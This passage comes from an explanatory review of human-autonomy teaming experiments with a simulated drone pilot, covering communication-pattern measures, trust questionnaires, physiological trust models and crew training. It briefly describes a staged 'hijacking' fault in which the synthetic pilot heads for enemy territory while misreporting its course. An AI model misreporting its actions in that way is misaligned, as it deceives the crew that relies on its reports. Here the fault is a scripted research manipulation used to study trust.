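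Minute 4 matches minute 1 and minute 5 matches minute 2, so the crew has repeated a two-minute sequence. If the researchers plot the minutes along both sides of a grid and put a dot at each recurrence, the dots for these two recurrences form a diagonal line. The other two dots are isolated.

*Determinism* is the share of recurrences that belong to such lines. Here it is two out of four, or 50 per cent. Demir gives the general formula, which in words is:

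determinism = (sum of *l* × *P(l)* for lines of at least the minimum length) ÷ (sum of *l* × *P(l)* for lines of every length)

In the formula, *l* is the length of a diagonal line and *P(l)* is the number of lines of that length. A lone dot counts as a line of length 1. The example has one line of length 2 and two of length 1, so with a minimum length of 2, the formula gives (2 × 1) ÷ (1 × 2 + 2 × 1), which is again 50 per cent.

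The measure doesn't reflect what people write, how many messages they send within a minute or whom they send them to. Silence also counts as a state like any other. If nobody typed for all six minutes, every minute would match every other, giving 15 recurrences, 14 of them in lines, and a determinism of 93 per cent. The figure would be the same if everybody typed in every minute. Demir notes that the high determinism of one software crew tended to come from minutes when all three members were silent.

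How often people type affects determinism even when their typing has no pattern. If three people each type at random in 70 per cent of minutes, their determinism should be about 35 per cent with a minimum line length of 2. If each types at random in 80 per cent of minutes, it rises to about 53 per cent. A crew can therefore appear more "organised" only because its members leave fewer minutes blank. To separate the pattern of typing from its amount, researchers could shuffle each person's minutes many times and check whether the real crew's determinism is higher than that of the shuffled versions.

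### Rigid, unstable and metastable crews

The laboratory calls crews *rigid* if their communication is highly repetitive and *unstable* if it has little repetition. *Metastable* crews fall between the two, with a recognisable pattern that they can depart from. Demir argues that metastable crews do best, because a rigid crew can't adapt to a fault and an unstable one has no dependable routine.

The published percentages come from single crews that Demir uses as illustrations, not from averages:

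| Experiment | Example crew | Determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Belief experiment | Believed the pilot was human | 46% |
| | Believed the pilot was a computer | 77.6% |
| ACT-R experiment | Software pilot | 52% |
| | Novice pilot | 34% |
| | Expert pilot | 47% |
| 22-team experiment, tenth mission | High performer | 48% |
| | Low performer | 54% |

The ACT-R experiment provides the main support for the theory. Demir reports that, across all crews, those with software pilots were rigid, those with novices were unstable, and those with experts were metastable and performed best. *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* analyses the same three conditions and assumes that coordination and performance have a nonlinear relationship, so more stability could help up to a point and then do harm.

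But the expert crews also had a more skilled pilot, who could have improved performance and made communication moderately regular even if neither affected the other. Comparing three groups is also weak evidence that a middle value is best, because the results form a peak whenever the middle group does best. A more convincing test would check whether crews with moderately regular communication outperform the others when all crews have the same kind of pilot.

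The belief experiment provides some evidence of this sort, since all the pilots were ordinary participants. In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke told some crews that their pilot was synthetic, and those crews communicated more predictably than the others. Greater predictability was associated with lower target processing efficiency, more strongly in these crews than in the others. The example crew at 77.6 per cent was nevertheless a high performer, so a crew with a rigid communication pattern can still do well.

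In the 22-team examples, Demir describes the high performer, with 48 per cent determinism, as more rigid than the low performer, with 54 per cent. But by Demir's definition, higher determinism means more repetition, so the low performer was more rigid. The description is probably a mistake, because the same article concludes that more flexible crews overcame more failures, which agrees with the percentages. A six-point gap between two crews is too small to support either reading.

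The plots behind those two percentages are more informative. In the high-performing crew, all three members typed more during each of the mission's three faults, and the crew overcame them all, including the hijacking. The low-performing crew also typed more during the automation failure and overcame it. But its navigator sent nothing during the autonomy failure, and its photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed during the hijacking or was unaware of it. A trainer could address a specific problem like the navigator's silence, but a single percentage for the whole mission conceals it.

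### How fast does a crew reorganise?

Determinism describes a whole mission, but Grimm and colleagues wanted to time a crew's response to each fault. They also wanted to include the drone and its controls along with the messages, so they used the entropy measure described earlier.

The researchers' calculation uses 39 signals every second: nine about messages, nine about the vehicle and 21 about the controls. Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of a two-minute window spent in each state. A crew that stays in one state for the whole window has an entropy of 0. Dividing the time equally between two states gives an entropy of 1, and dividing it equally among four gives 2. The researchers calculate entropy separately for messages, vehicle and controls, and also for the whole system.

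They then take three times from the start of the fault:

- the *initial* time, when entropy first reaches an extreme value
- the *peak* time, when it reaches its most extreme value
- the *end* time, when it is last at an extreme value.

Shorter times should mean that a crew was quicker to recognise the need for change, adapt and settle down. However, the researchers define "extreme" relative to the other entropy values during the same fault, so every fault has all three times. Even a crew that never notices anything wrong will have a peak, because its ordinary work fluctuates too.

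A second measure estimates how novel the reorganisation is. The program finds earlier moments when entropy was close to its present value, then forecasts entropy by averaging what happened over the 20 seconds after each of them. Suppose entropy is 2.0 now, and after similar moments it went to 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The forecast is 2.2. If the actual value is 3.0, the error is 0.8. A reorganisation with a large error counts as novel.

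This idea of novelty is very different from Lematta's. If a photographer routes a request through the navigator for the first time but the overall variety of activity changes as usual, the forecast will be accurate and the novelty score will be low. A familiar burst of activity can score high if it comes at an unexpected moment.

Grimm and colleagues tested whether faster reorganisation went with better results in the 22-team and 30-team experiments. In the 22-team experiment, the link was clearest for autonomy failures. Crews whose vehicle activity changed sooner had higher target processing efficiency, with correlations of about −0.32 to −0.33. These are modest, accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation in efficiency. Some of the link may come from how efficiency is scored, because the score falls with every second the drone spends near the target, and a crew that quickly corrects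 the drone's flight will usually leave sooner.

For automation failures, several of the correlations went in the opposite direction, with slower reorganisation weakly associated with better mission scores and more recoveries (0.15 to 0.21). Only one of the 22-team experiment's significant results linked the timing of message activity to performance, with a correlation of −0.16.

The researchers tested 192 correlations in the 22-team experiment, so chance is a serious concern. About ten would be significant at the 5 per cent level even if there were no real relationships. The researchers found 32, but these weren't all separate confirmations, because the initial, peak and end times usually gave almost identical results. To deal with the problem of chance, they concentrated on correlations stronger than 0.3.

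The 30-team experiment included six kinds of fault. The same set of tests for each would contain 576 correlations, of which about 29 should be significant by chance. The researchers report 41, a small excess, and many of them are again in groups of three. The link between vehicle timing and efficiency in autonomy failures did not reappear. In those failures, slower reorganisation instead went with better mission scores.

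The more complex faults gave stronger results. For the hybrid failure, crews whose message activity changed sooner were more likely to recover, with correlations of about −0.37 to −0.43. In the hijacking, faster changes in vehicle activity went with higher mission scores, with correlations of −0.44 to −0.53. Each crew met these faults only once, so each correlation is based on about 30 observations at most. Grimm and colleagues conclude that faster reorganisation predicts greater effectiveness, but concede that they can't predict which part of the system will matter for a given fault. The general idea is reasonable, but a trainer could not yet use reorganisation times to judge a particular crew.

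The amount of reorganisation shows that something has happened to the crew more reliably than it predicts how well the crew will cope. Entropy was higher during faults than during routine work in both experiments, but high, medium and low performers showed similar increases. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* found that crews with the software pilot reorganised less in the ACT-R experiment, but the pilots differed there as well as the crews.

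Total message volume did not separate the performance groups in the 22-team experiment either. The coded pushes and pulls did, though partly because of how the researchers defined success. A crew that sends many messages with the wrong altitude is as active as one that sends the same number with the right altitude, so a measure based only on activity is unlikely to distinguish them. Someone still has to read the messages, or train software to do it, and check whether the information was correct and reached the person who needed it.

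## What do failures do to trust, and how is trust measured?

A chat log can show that the photographer stopped writing to the pilot, but not why. The photographer may have given up on the pilot, or may have had nothing to say. So researchers mostly ask people what they think of the pilot.

### The questionnaires

The shortest measure is a single statement, "I trusted the synthetic pilot", which participants rate on a scale of agreement. It takes only a few seconds to answer, though a photographer who trusts the pilot to fly the drone but not to understand a message has to give a single rating that covers both.

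The longer questionnaires come from research on trust between people at work. In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to somebody's actions without being able to monitor or control them. They also named three qualities that make somebody trustworthy. *Ability* is having the skills for the task, *benevolence* is wanting to do good for the person who trusts you, and *integrity* is keeping to principles that person accepts.

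McNeese and colleagues adapted this work into 25 statements for the 22-team experiment. Bhatti and colleagues used 18 statements in the 30-team experiment, nine about each teammate. Several of the statements are directly about vulnerability, such as one on whether participants would let the pilot have complete control over the participants' own task.

In response to these statements, participants in the 22-team experiment reported more trust in each other than in the pilot. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 4.18 for wishing they had a good way to keep an eye on the pilot and 3.30 for wishing the same about their human teammate. They averaged 2.67 for being comfortable giving the pilot a critical task without monitoring it, and 3.63 for doing the same with their human teammate.

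Other statements suit a drone crew less well. In one, participants rate whether they would give the pilot the benefit of the doubt if someone questioned its motives. A participant who believes that the pilot is a program may not think it has any motives, and then a rating of 3 is hard to interpret. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* that benevolence concerns relationships between people and may not develop in the same way towards a machine.

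### Two questionnaires and 19 failures

Participants in the 22-team experiment rated their trust after the fourth mission and again after the tenth. They had experienced six failures before the first questionnaire, so there is no rating from before the pilot first failed. Between the two questionnaires, they experienced 13 more failures and had a break of one or two weeks.

The last of those failures, the hijacking, came at the end of the tenth mission. People whose pilot has just headed for enemy territory while misreporting its course may well rate it poorly, even if they had trusted it all day. The second questionnaire may therefore mostly reflect the hijacking.

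With two ratings, researchers can tell whether trust changed over the whole period, but not whether it fell steadily or dropped sharply after one failure and then partly recovered. They also can't separate the effect of the failures from that of boredom or tiredness, because every crew had failures.

*The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cohen, Demir and colleagues) cites an earlier analysis of the same experiment that linked the decline in trust to autonomy failures but not to automation failures. Every crew faced nine failures of each type, so the link must depend on how well different crews coped. This is weaker evidence than comparing crews that had autonomy failures with crews that didn't.

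The 30-team experiment has a better baseline because participants completed the first questionnaire after a mission with no failures, but they again completed the second straight after a hijacking. Johnson and colleagues' comparison of trust between the experiment's three training groups is a separate matter.

Bhatti (2021) criticizes questionnaires in general for capturing trust only after the fact or at a specific time. Repeating a survey would track trust more closely, but Cohen and colleagues worry that it could distort the results. Asking people after every failure whether they still trust the pilot may itself lower their trust.

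### Did trust in the pilot fall?

McNeese and colleagues report that average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second, on the five-point scale. They describe the fall as significant at the 5 per cent level, but their table gives a p-value of 0.051 for the overall difference between sessions. Missing the threshold by 0.001 hardly changes the strength of the evidence. The bigger problem is that it is unclear what the trust scores measure.

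In their description of the questionnaire, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement, but their results use the reverse scale. If the description were right, the figures would mean that people trusted the pilot more after 19 failures than after six, and more than they trusted each other. That is hard to believe, so the mistake is probably in the description.

The negatively worded statements are a second difficulty. Strongly agreeing with a statement about wanting to keep an eye on the pilot expresses distrust, so researchers normally reverse the scores for such statements before averaging. Bhatti and colleagues reversed four of their 18 statements. McNeese and colleagues don't mention reversing any, and they print the scores for individual statements unreversed. If they also used unreversed scores in their overall analysis, growing distrust would have raised some scores and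 lowered others, and the average would partly measure how readily people agree with statements in general.

They also don't explain which statements produced the figures of 4.09 and 3.54. Both are well above participants' ratings for letting the pilot have complete control of their task (2.30) and for giving it a critical task (2.67). The two figures may come from the single statement about trusting the pilot.

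McNeese and colleagues report an even larger fall, from 3.24 to 2.35, in what they call team trust. If this includes trust between the two humans, the pilot's failures may not fully explain the fall. After six missions in about seven hours, people may have rated everyone less generously.

Failures still probably reduce trust, though the size of the fall is much less certain. Cohen and colleagues found a fall among the photographers, although they were analysing the same experiment, and Bhatti and colleagues report that a different set of crews trusted the pilot less after failures.

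### Do less successful crews trust the pilot less?

McNeese and colleagues also conclude that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than medium- and high-performing crews did. The journal article *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) repeats the claim.

Across all 25 statements, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.715). Trust didn't fall significantly more in one group than in another either (p = 0.526). The claim depends on individual statements, because the pattern of answers differed between groups (p = 0.002). Six statements produced significant differences between at least two groups:

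| Statement, shortened | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would not let my human teammate influence important issues | 3.50 | 2.88 | 2.58 |
| I wish I could keep an eye on my human teammate | 4.00 | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| I would tell the pilot about my mistakes | 3.31 | 4.35 | 3.79 |
| I would tell my human teammate about my mistakes | 3.50 | 4.30 | 4.33 |
| I would share an unpopular opinion with my human teammate | 3.25 | 4.05 | 3.83 |
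| I would speak freely to my human teammate about a problem I helped cause | 3.81 | 4.60 | 4.13 |

Only one of the six statements is about the pilot, and it concerns admitting mistakes, which is a rather indirect sign of trust in a machine. On that statement, only the low and medium performers differ significantly from each other, and the high performers fall between them. So the table doesn't support the claim that high performers trusted the pilot more than low performers.

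Some of these differences may also be due to chance. Comparing three groups on 25 statements takes 75 comparisons, and about four of those should be significant at the 5 per cent level even if the groups are the same. The table contains about seven significant differences, and the test that McNeese and colleagues used does not correct for the number of comparisons. The low group was also very small, probably four crews.

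The table has more data on trust between the two humans. High performers felt much less need to monitor each other than low performers did, and were more willing to admit mistakes to each other. This could matter a lot when a fault starts, because a navigator who is afraid of looking foolish may not mention that something seems wrong.

Even if the differences are real, they don't show that trust improves performance. McNeese and colleagues write that "low trust causes team performance issues", but elsewhere they leave the direction of causation open. Poor performance could also lower trust, since crews that keep missing photographs have good reason to think less of the pilot and of each other. Researchers could learn more by testing whether trust after the fourth mission predicts recoveries in the next six, controlling for each crew's earlier performance.

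More trust may not be better. Bhatti and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Demir and colleagues in which crews with moderate trust recovered best from autonomy failures, while crews with very low or very high trust did worse. That fits the staged failures, since some are harder to handle with too little trust and others with too much.

### Sending information and trusting a teammate

Bhatti and colleagues wanted to know whether information pushing could be used to measure trust instead of a questionnaire. They reasoned that people come to trust a teammate who works out what information they need and sends it without being asked. If so, researchers could track trust from the chat log without interrupting anyone.

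The researchers compared the fault-free first mission of the 30-team experiment with the four missions that had failures. For each direction of communication, such as navigator to photographer or photographer to pilot, they asked whether trust and information pushing changed together.

The abstract and the detailed results conflict on how failures affected the pushing of information. According to the abstract, pushing and trust both rose between the humans and both fell between the humans and the pilot. In the detailed results, the navigator pushed significantly more information to the pilot when there were failures, and the photographer's pushing to the pilot did not change significantly (p = 0.060). The discussion matches the detailed results, so the abstract is probably wrong about pushing.

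The findings on trust between the humans also conflict. According to the results section, the navigator trusted the photographer significantly less after the missions with failures, but according to the discussion section, trust between the humans tended to increase. The paper is more consistent about the pilot, which people trusted less after the failures.

If people sent the pilot more information while trusting it less, how much information they push can't be a simple measure of their trust. A navigator may keep resending the altitude limits because they don't trust the pilot to have understood them.

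The experiment also couldn't test whether pushing information builds trust in the pilot, because the script never let the pilot push information to anyone. For the two humans, Bhatti and colleagues compared average pushing and average trust at two points, but did not test whether people who received more unasked information trusted their teammate more. They suggest this as future work and acknowledge that trust might lead people to share information, instead of the other way round.

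### Calling the pilot "it"

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of trust in how people wrote to and about the pilot during the 22-team experiment. During the missions, two experimenters marked messages that treated the pilot as a person or as a thing. A message treated it as a person if it called the pilot "he" or "she", asked how it felt, or said "please" or "sorry" to it, and as a thing if it called the pilot "it" or "the synthetic agent". The experimenters agreed only moderately on the first category (a kappa of 0.51) and better on the second (0.74).

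The sample messages participants received contained neither kind of wording, so people chose these words themselves. But "please" is weak evidence that somebody sees a computer as human, because many people type it out of habit and may drop it when they are busy.

The overall tests found no significant change in personal or impersonal language across the ten missions. In exploratory comparisons of individual missions, Cohen and colleagues found that people used less personal language in the eighth and ninth missions than in the second, and more impersonal language in the tenth than in the first or fourth. They report seven significant differences, but there are 45 possible pairs of missions for each category, so four or five of the 90 comparisons should be significant by chance.

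Both kinds of language became more common in the tenth mission, when the hijacking happened. If they were opposite signs of how human the pilot seemed, one should have fallen as the other rose. A simpler explanation is that people had more to say about the pilot once it started behaving strangely.

Photographers began with more trust in the pilot than navigators did, as rated on a single statement. Their ratings then fell significantly (p = 0.048), and the two roles no longer differed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that photographers adjusted their opinion more because they negotiate with the pilot, while navigators mostly send it information. That is plausible, but the change over time did not differ significantly between the roles, so the navigators' trust may have fallen by a similar amount.

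Cohen and colleagues think the declines in personal language, recoveries from autonomy failures and photographers' trust are connected. They propose that a machine could monitor such language and respond with an explanation or an apology. Their results are too weak to support this yet, and frequent apologies over small changes in wording, such as a missing "please", would soon annoy users.

### Experiments that separate the effect of failure

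Two experiments on other tasks address some of the weaknesses of the drone questionnaires. One collected ratings after every trial and varied the order of the failures, and the other included a group that experienced no failures.

Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University recruited 20 students, rather than working drone operators, for *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (2025). The students used a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which one person handles four tasks at once. They kept a crosshair on a target with a joystick, while automation normally managed the warning lights, radio settings and fuel pumps.

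Each student completed ten six-minute trials in random order. One trial had no failures. In the other nine, the automation failed during one, two or three one-minute periods, and the failure affected one, two or three of the automated tasks. After every trial, they completed a 12-statement questionnaire about trust in automated systems.

Trust was lower after failures but levelled off as they increased, a pattern the researchers call a plateau. It was significantly lower after one period of failure than after none, but a second or third period made no significant further difference. Trust also fell significantly when failures spread from one task to two, but not from two to three.

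A drone crew's trust might level off in the same way, and most of the damage could come from the first few failures. The 22-team experiment would have missed this early damage because participants experienced six failures before they rated the pilot. However, the failures in the Beijing experiment always spread in the same order, from the warning lights to the radio and then to the pumps. The drop in trust when failures spread from one task to two could therefore be due to losing the radio automation in particular.

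A statistical analysis in the same study suggested that failures increased the students' workload by lowering their trust. People who distrust automation may check it more, which is tiring. But the students rated trust and workload together at the end of each trial, so it is just as possible that they distrusted the automation because it left them so much to do.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues asked how a machine's failures affect the human's own trustworthiness. Their 54 participants each played twice a computer game in which a person and a robot move boxes out of a house. Some boxes are so heavy that the two have to carry them together. For half the participants, the robot performed badly in the second game, breaking boxes, putting them in the wrong place and fetching them in the wrong order.

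| Average | Reliable robot, game 1 | Reliable robot, game 2 | Failing robot, game 1 | Failing robot, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot, from 1 to 5 | 4.15 | 4.02 | 4.15 | 1.44 |
| Participants' rating of their own trustworthiness | 48.0 | 59.3 | 45.7 | 30.6 |
| Seconds to answer the robot's call for help | 12.1 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 30.4 |

Trust barely changed when people played again with the reliable robot, so the failures are a convincing explanation for the collapse in the other group. That fall is about five times as large as the one McNeese and colleagues report, but the two robots are hardly comparable. The box-moving robot made up to 15 mistakes in one short game, and the participants could do little to correct them.

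Participants also took twice as long to help the failing robot as they had before, while those with a reliable robot got quicker. The effects on helping and on self-rated trustworthiness were both small (p = 0.04 for each). Three other possible signs of cooperation, including how often participants asked the robot for help, showed no significant effect.

Whether slower help makes somebody less trustworthy is debatable. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that a person who leaves the robot waiting because it keeps dropping boxes may just be trying to score more points. But slower help may harm the team whatever the reason. In the drone task, a pilot that misunderstands a message needs its teammates to keep answering, and a photographer who has become slow to reply makes the fault last longer.

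### Saying one thing and doing another

The time people take to answer a call for help measures their behaviour. If trust questionnaires measure something useful, they should predict such behaviour, including how much of a task people hand over to a machine.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this with 17 active-duty military aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators completed four trials of about five minutes on MATB-II, the US Army's version of the four-task simulator. Automation was available for all four tasks. Aviators could switch it on themselves at any time, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. The automation was about 70 per cent accurate in two trials and 90 per cent accurate in the other two.

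Before the trials, the aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they rated their trust in the automation they had just used. The simulator recorded how long they left the automation on.

People who generally trusted automation also reported more trust in this system (p = 0.047). But neither rating significantly predicted how long they used it, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted prompts. The abstract gives p-values above 0.48 for all of these tests, but the results include one of 0.386, which is also far from significant.

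The task made much more difference. Each task came up 68 times across aviators and trials. The aviators switched on the automation unprompted 59 times for managing fuel and 51 times for tracking a target, but only 25 times for communications and 24 for monitoring the system. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. These results fit the view that trust is only one influence on reliance.

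Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap", but their sample is too small to show that trust has no effect on use. With 17 people who each have one score for general trust, a simple correlation must be about 0.48 or stronger to reach significance, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. The post-trial questionnaire also covered the automation as a whole, while the aviators decided about each task separately. Questions about each task might have predicted their choices better.

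The aviators did not use the 90 per cent accurate automation significantly more than the 70 per cent accurate automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both were good enough for people with four tasks to do. Five minutes may also be too short to notice the difference. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about using reliance as a direct measure of trust calibration, because a person can reasonably rely equally on two machines while knowing that one is better.

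Participants in the drone experiments can't take the controls, so researchers would have to look for smaller signs of distrust, such as a navigator asking the pilot to confirm its altitude when the figure is already on the screen.

### Inferring trust from the brain and body

Some researchers hope to avoid questionnaires by inferring trust from physical signals, which they can record continuously. Two studies from 2025 tried this with people supervising simulated machines.

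*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used the widest range of signals. Twelve participants checked the work of a system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. They wore sensors that measured heart activity, breathing, sweat, eye movements, and electrical activity and blood oxygen in the brain. The computer also recorded their behaviour, such as how often they reviewed the system's decisions and agreed with them. Every 45 seconds, the task paused and they moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system.

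Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, inferred trust from electrical brain activity alone, recorded from 62 points on the scalp. Ten students supervised a robot arm that was supposedly stowing equipment on the International Space Station. They could move a slider to report their trust whenever their opinion changed.

| | Rindfuss and colleagues | Bales and colleagues |
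|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the machine | 67% or 84% | 30% or 90% |
| Length of the experiment | Four sessions on different days | About an hour |
| Trust ratings | 192 per person, 2,304 in total | 66 to 281 per person |
| Statistical model | One for all participants | A separate one for each participant |
| Data for testing the model | Whole trials that the model had not used | Randomly chosen moments that the model had not used |

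Rindfuss and colleagues' model accounted for an average of 64 per cent of the variation in trust ratings from trials that were not used to build it. Its typical error was about 13 per cent of the slider's length. That is impressive for a rating that can change every 45 seconds, but the signals from the body may explain only part of this accuracy.

The model could also use participants' age, personality scores and other background information, which can nearly identify each person in a group of 12. Some participants nearly always gave high ratings and others low ones, so a model that can distinguish participants can predict ratings fairly well without detecting any change in trust. A useful comparison would be a model that uses no sensor data and predicts each person's average rating for the session.

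Five of the 16 measures that the researchers took from the task were not observations of behaviour either. Three were the session, trial and 45-second period numbers, which show only how far a participant had got. The fourth was whether the system's explanations used natural or robotic language, which the experimenters chose. The fifth was participants' own answer, after each trial, about how much they had relied on the system's recommendations. A working system could record the first four itself, but using the fifth would still require a questionnaire.

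The model did worse on people it had no data from, so each new user would have to spend time rating their trust before the model could be much use. It also did worse for the participants whose trust swung most sharply, which is a serious weakness for studying failures because researchers want to detect sudden drops in trust.

Bales and colleagues compared measuring the strength of activity in separate brain regions with measuring how activity in different regions rises and falls together. The second method usually gave smaller errors. For one of the seven sets of regions they tried, it did so for all ten participants.

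The improvement was only 1 to 8 per cent for four of the participants. For one participant it was more than 55 per cent, but mainly because the first method had done so badly. The published figures imply that its typical error for this person was nearly 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas always guessing 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5.

The testing method may also make the models look more accurate than they are. Bales and colleagues randomly divided moments from the same hour, using some to build a model and others to test it. Brain activity and trust both tend to be similar from one moment to the next, so a model could do well by detecting roughly when in the session a moment occurred. Holding back whole trials for testing, as Rindfuss and colleagues did, is stricter.

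Both groups of researchers judged their models by how closely the models' output matched participants' own ratings. Rindfuss and colleagues also checked the slider against the 12-statement questionnaire that the Beijing researchers used, and found that the two shared about 72 per cent of their variation. This is good evidence that a quick rating can replace a longer questionnaire, but both are self-reports, and people use sliders differently. Bales and colleagues found that participants who moved the slider most often and furthest had the least successful models, and that some seemed to slide it back and forth while making up their minds.

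If the gap that Ranes and colleagues describe is real, a model could predict people's ratings perfectly and still not predict whether they will use the machine. To find out, researchers would have to test the model on later decisions that were not in its data, such as whether somebody checks the machine's next answer or overrides it. They would also need to vary workload and reliability separately. Ranes and colleagues also recorded heart activity and eye movements, but left them out of their analysis because they considered these signals a better guide to stress than to trust. For example, a photographer's heart may race because the pilot has ignored a message or because only ten seconds are left to take the picture.

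## Can training prepare a team for failures?

Failures slow drone crews down, leave them with fewer photographs, and probably lower their trust in the pilot. Johnson and colleagues tested whether a little extra preparation could reduce the loss of performance or trust. In the 30-team training experiment, each crew received one of three kinds of training, with ten crews per kind, and then flew the same five missions. Of the 60 participants, 52 were men.

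### Designing the training

The researchers based the training on their comparison of the best and worst crews in the 22-team experiment. For automation failures, they designed *coordination training*, which encourages crews to share information quickly. For autonomy failures, they designed *calibration training* to give people realistic expectations of the pilot and encourage them to persist with it.

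In *Effective Team Interaction for Adaptive Training and Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019) had already argued, based on two failures in pilot tests, that crews should learn how to interact as well as how to do their own jobs. Two failures and a few crews are enough evidence to suggest a training method, as long as researchers then test it on new crews, as Johnson and colleagues did.

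Coordination training relied on entrainment, with a practice pilot modelled on the expert from the ACT-R experiment. This time the pilot set a good example for only one practice mission and then returned to its standard script, so the researchers could see whether the habit lasted.

Every crew had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission with a researcher guiding them:

| Training | Slides | Practice mission |
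|---|---|---|
| Control | Explain the controls, the roles and the routine for photographing a target, with some filler | The pilot waits the standard 60 seconds before sending or requesting essential information |
| Coordination | Also explain what information each member has, and encourage members to share it | The pilot waits only 20 seconds, and offers and requests information earlier |
| Calibration | Also warn that the pilot is "still in development", makes mistakes and requires persistence | The pilot keeps the 60-second delay but also replies late, and the researcher tells participants to resend the message because the pilot may be malfunctioning |

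Calibration training is a form of *trust dampening*, which means lowering people's expectations of a machine before it fails so that the failure damages their trust less.

### Predictions and results

The p-values in this table are for the overall comparison of the three groups. For trust, that comparison is of how the groups' trust changed between the two questionnaires.

| Prediction | Result | p |
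|---|---|---|
| Coordination training helps crews overcome automation failures | The groups did not differ significantly | 0.853 |
| Coordination training raises the anticipation ratio | The ratio was higher than in both other groups | 0.016 |
| Coordination training raises target processing efficiency | Efficiency was higher than with control training, but not significantly higher than with calibration training | 0.041 |
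| Calibration training helps crews overcome autonomy failures | It had no clear benefit, but crews with coordination training recovered more often than control crews | 0.036 |
| Calibration training keeps trust in the pilot steady | It did on a single statement | 0.005 |
| | It did not on the longer questionnaire | 0.214 |

The training meant for equipment faults helped with the pilot's faults instead. Johnson and colleagues suggest that automation failures required flexibility, such as sending a message through a different teammate, while coordination training had rehearsed only the normal routine. A pilot that misunderstands a message needs the same information again, and crews in the habit of volunteering information may have supplied it without a special plan.

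This explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results. It also doesn't fit the hijacking, one of the three autonomy failures, because sending a hijacked pilot more information would not have helped. Separate results for each failure would show whether coordination training helped mainly with the two comprehension errors, as the explanation implies.

The higher anticipation ratio probably came from crews volunteering more information, not only from asking fewer questions. In an earlier report on the same three kinds of training, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2020), crews with coordination training pushed information more often than the others, while all three groups pulled it about equally.

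That report also found that the extra pushing seemed to diminish over time, whereas the 2021 article describes the effects of training as lasting. In the later analysis, the groups' differences in anticipation ratio did not change significantly from mission to mission (p = 0.131), but with ten crews per group the researchers could easily have missed a gradual decline. If the habit fades within a seven-hour session, real crews would need regular refreshers.

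### Did the crews copy the pilot?

Johnson and colleagues credit entrainment, but the crews may simply have done as they were asked. The slides in coordination training told participants to share information, and Grimm and colleagues describe the practice pilot as a coach that instructed participants to send anything they had not sent in time. Johnson and colleagues describe subtler encouragement, with the pilot setting an example and asking for missing information.

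Which explanation is right matters more to someone designing a machine than to a trainer, because entrainment would mean that a machine with good communication habits can improve the habits of the people around it. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving one group only the slides and another only the prompt pilot.

Grimm and colleagues also tested whether training changed how crews reorganised during failures. The amount of reorganisation did not differ significantly between the groups. Among calibration crews, faster reorganisation went with better performance only in automation failures. Among coordination crews, slower changes in message activity went with better mission scores in automation failures. These results did not match the prediction that faster reorganisation would go with better performance, especially in automation failures after coordination training and in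 autonomy failures after calibration training.

These patterns probably mean very little. A full set of tests for the two groups would contain 384 correlations. About 19 of those should be significant by chance, and the researchers list only 12.

### Steady trust may not be accurate trust

After the fifth mission, crews with calibration training agreed with "I trusted the pilot" about as strongly as they had after the first. At that point, they trusted the pilot significantly more than the control crews (p = 0.002) and the coordination crews (p = 0.049) did. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the training appeared to calibrate trust.

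But steady trust can be misplaced. The pilot had failed repeatedly by the second questionnaire, so a crew whose trust fell may have judged it more accurately than one whose trust held steady. To measure calibration, researchers could ask participants to predict how many of their next ten messages the pilot will understand, then compare the predictions with the number it understands.

It is also unclear whether the training lowered expectations. If it had, calibration crews should have trusted the pilot less after the first mission, which had no failures, but Johnson and colleagues report a significant difference only at the end. Perhaps the warning made people more forgiving of an unfinished program's mistakes without lowering their expectations of it.

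The researchers offer a good reason why steadier trust did not improve recovery. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so participants' trust could affect only whether they relied on the pilot or gave up.

This doesn't explain why the other half of calibration training, the advice to be persistent, failed, even though persistence is the remedy for both comprehension errors. Crews in every group may already have been persisting because they had no alternative. Or practising with a late reply may have taught people to resend a message to a silent pilot, but not to a pilot that has replied and is flying at the wrong altitude.

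### When calibrated trust would help

Calibrated trust should matter more when people can choose whether to rely on the machine. For example, a version of the drone task could let the photographer take over the altitude control for one target. This would take 60 seconds, so the crew would lose 60 points of target processing efficiency. If the photographer left the altitude to the pilot and the pilot got it wrong, the crew would miss the photograph and lose 200 points. Taking over would be worthwhile when the chance of a mistake was above 30 per cent, because 30 per cent of 200 is 60.

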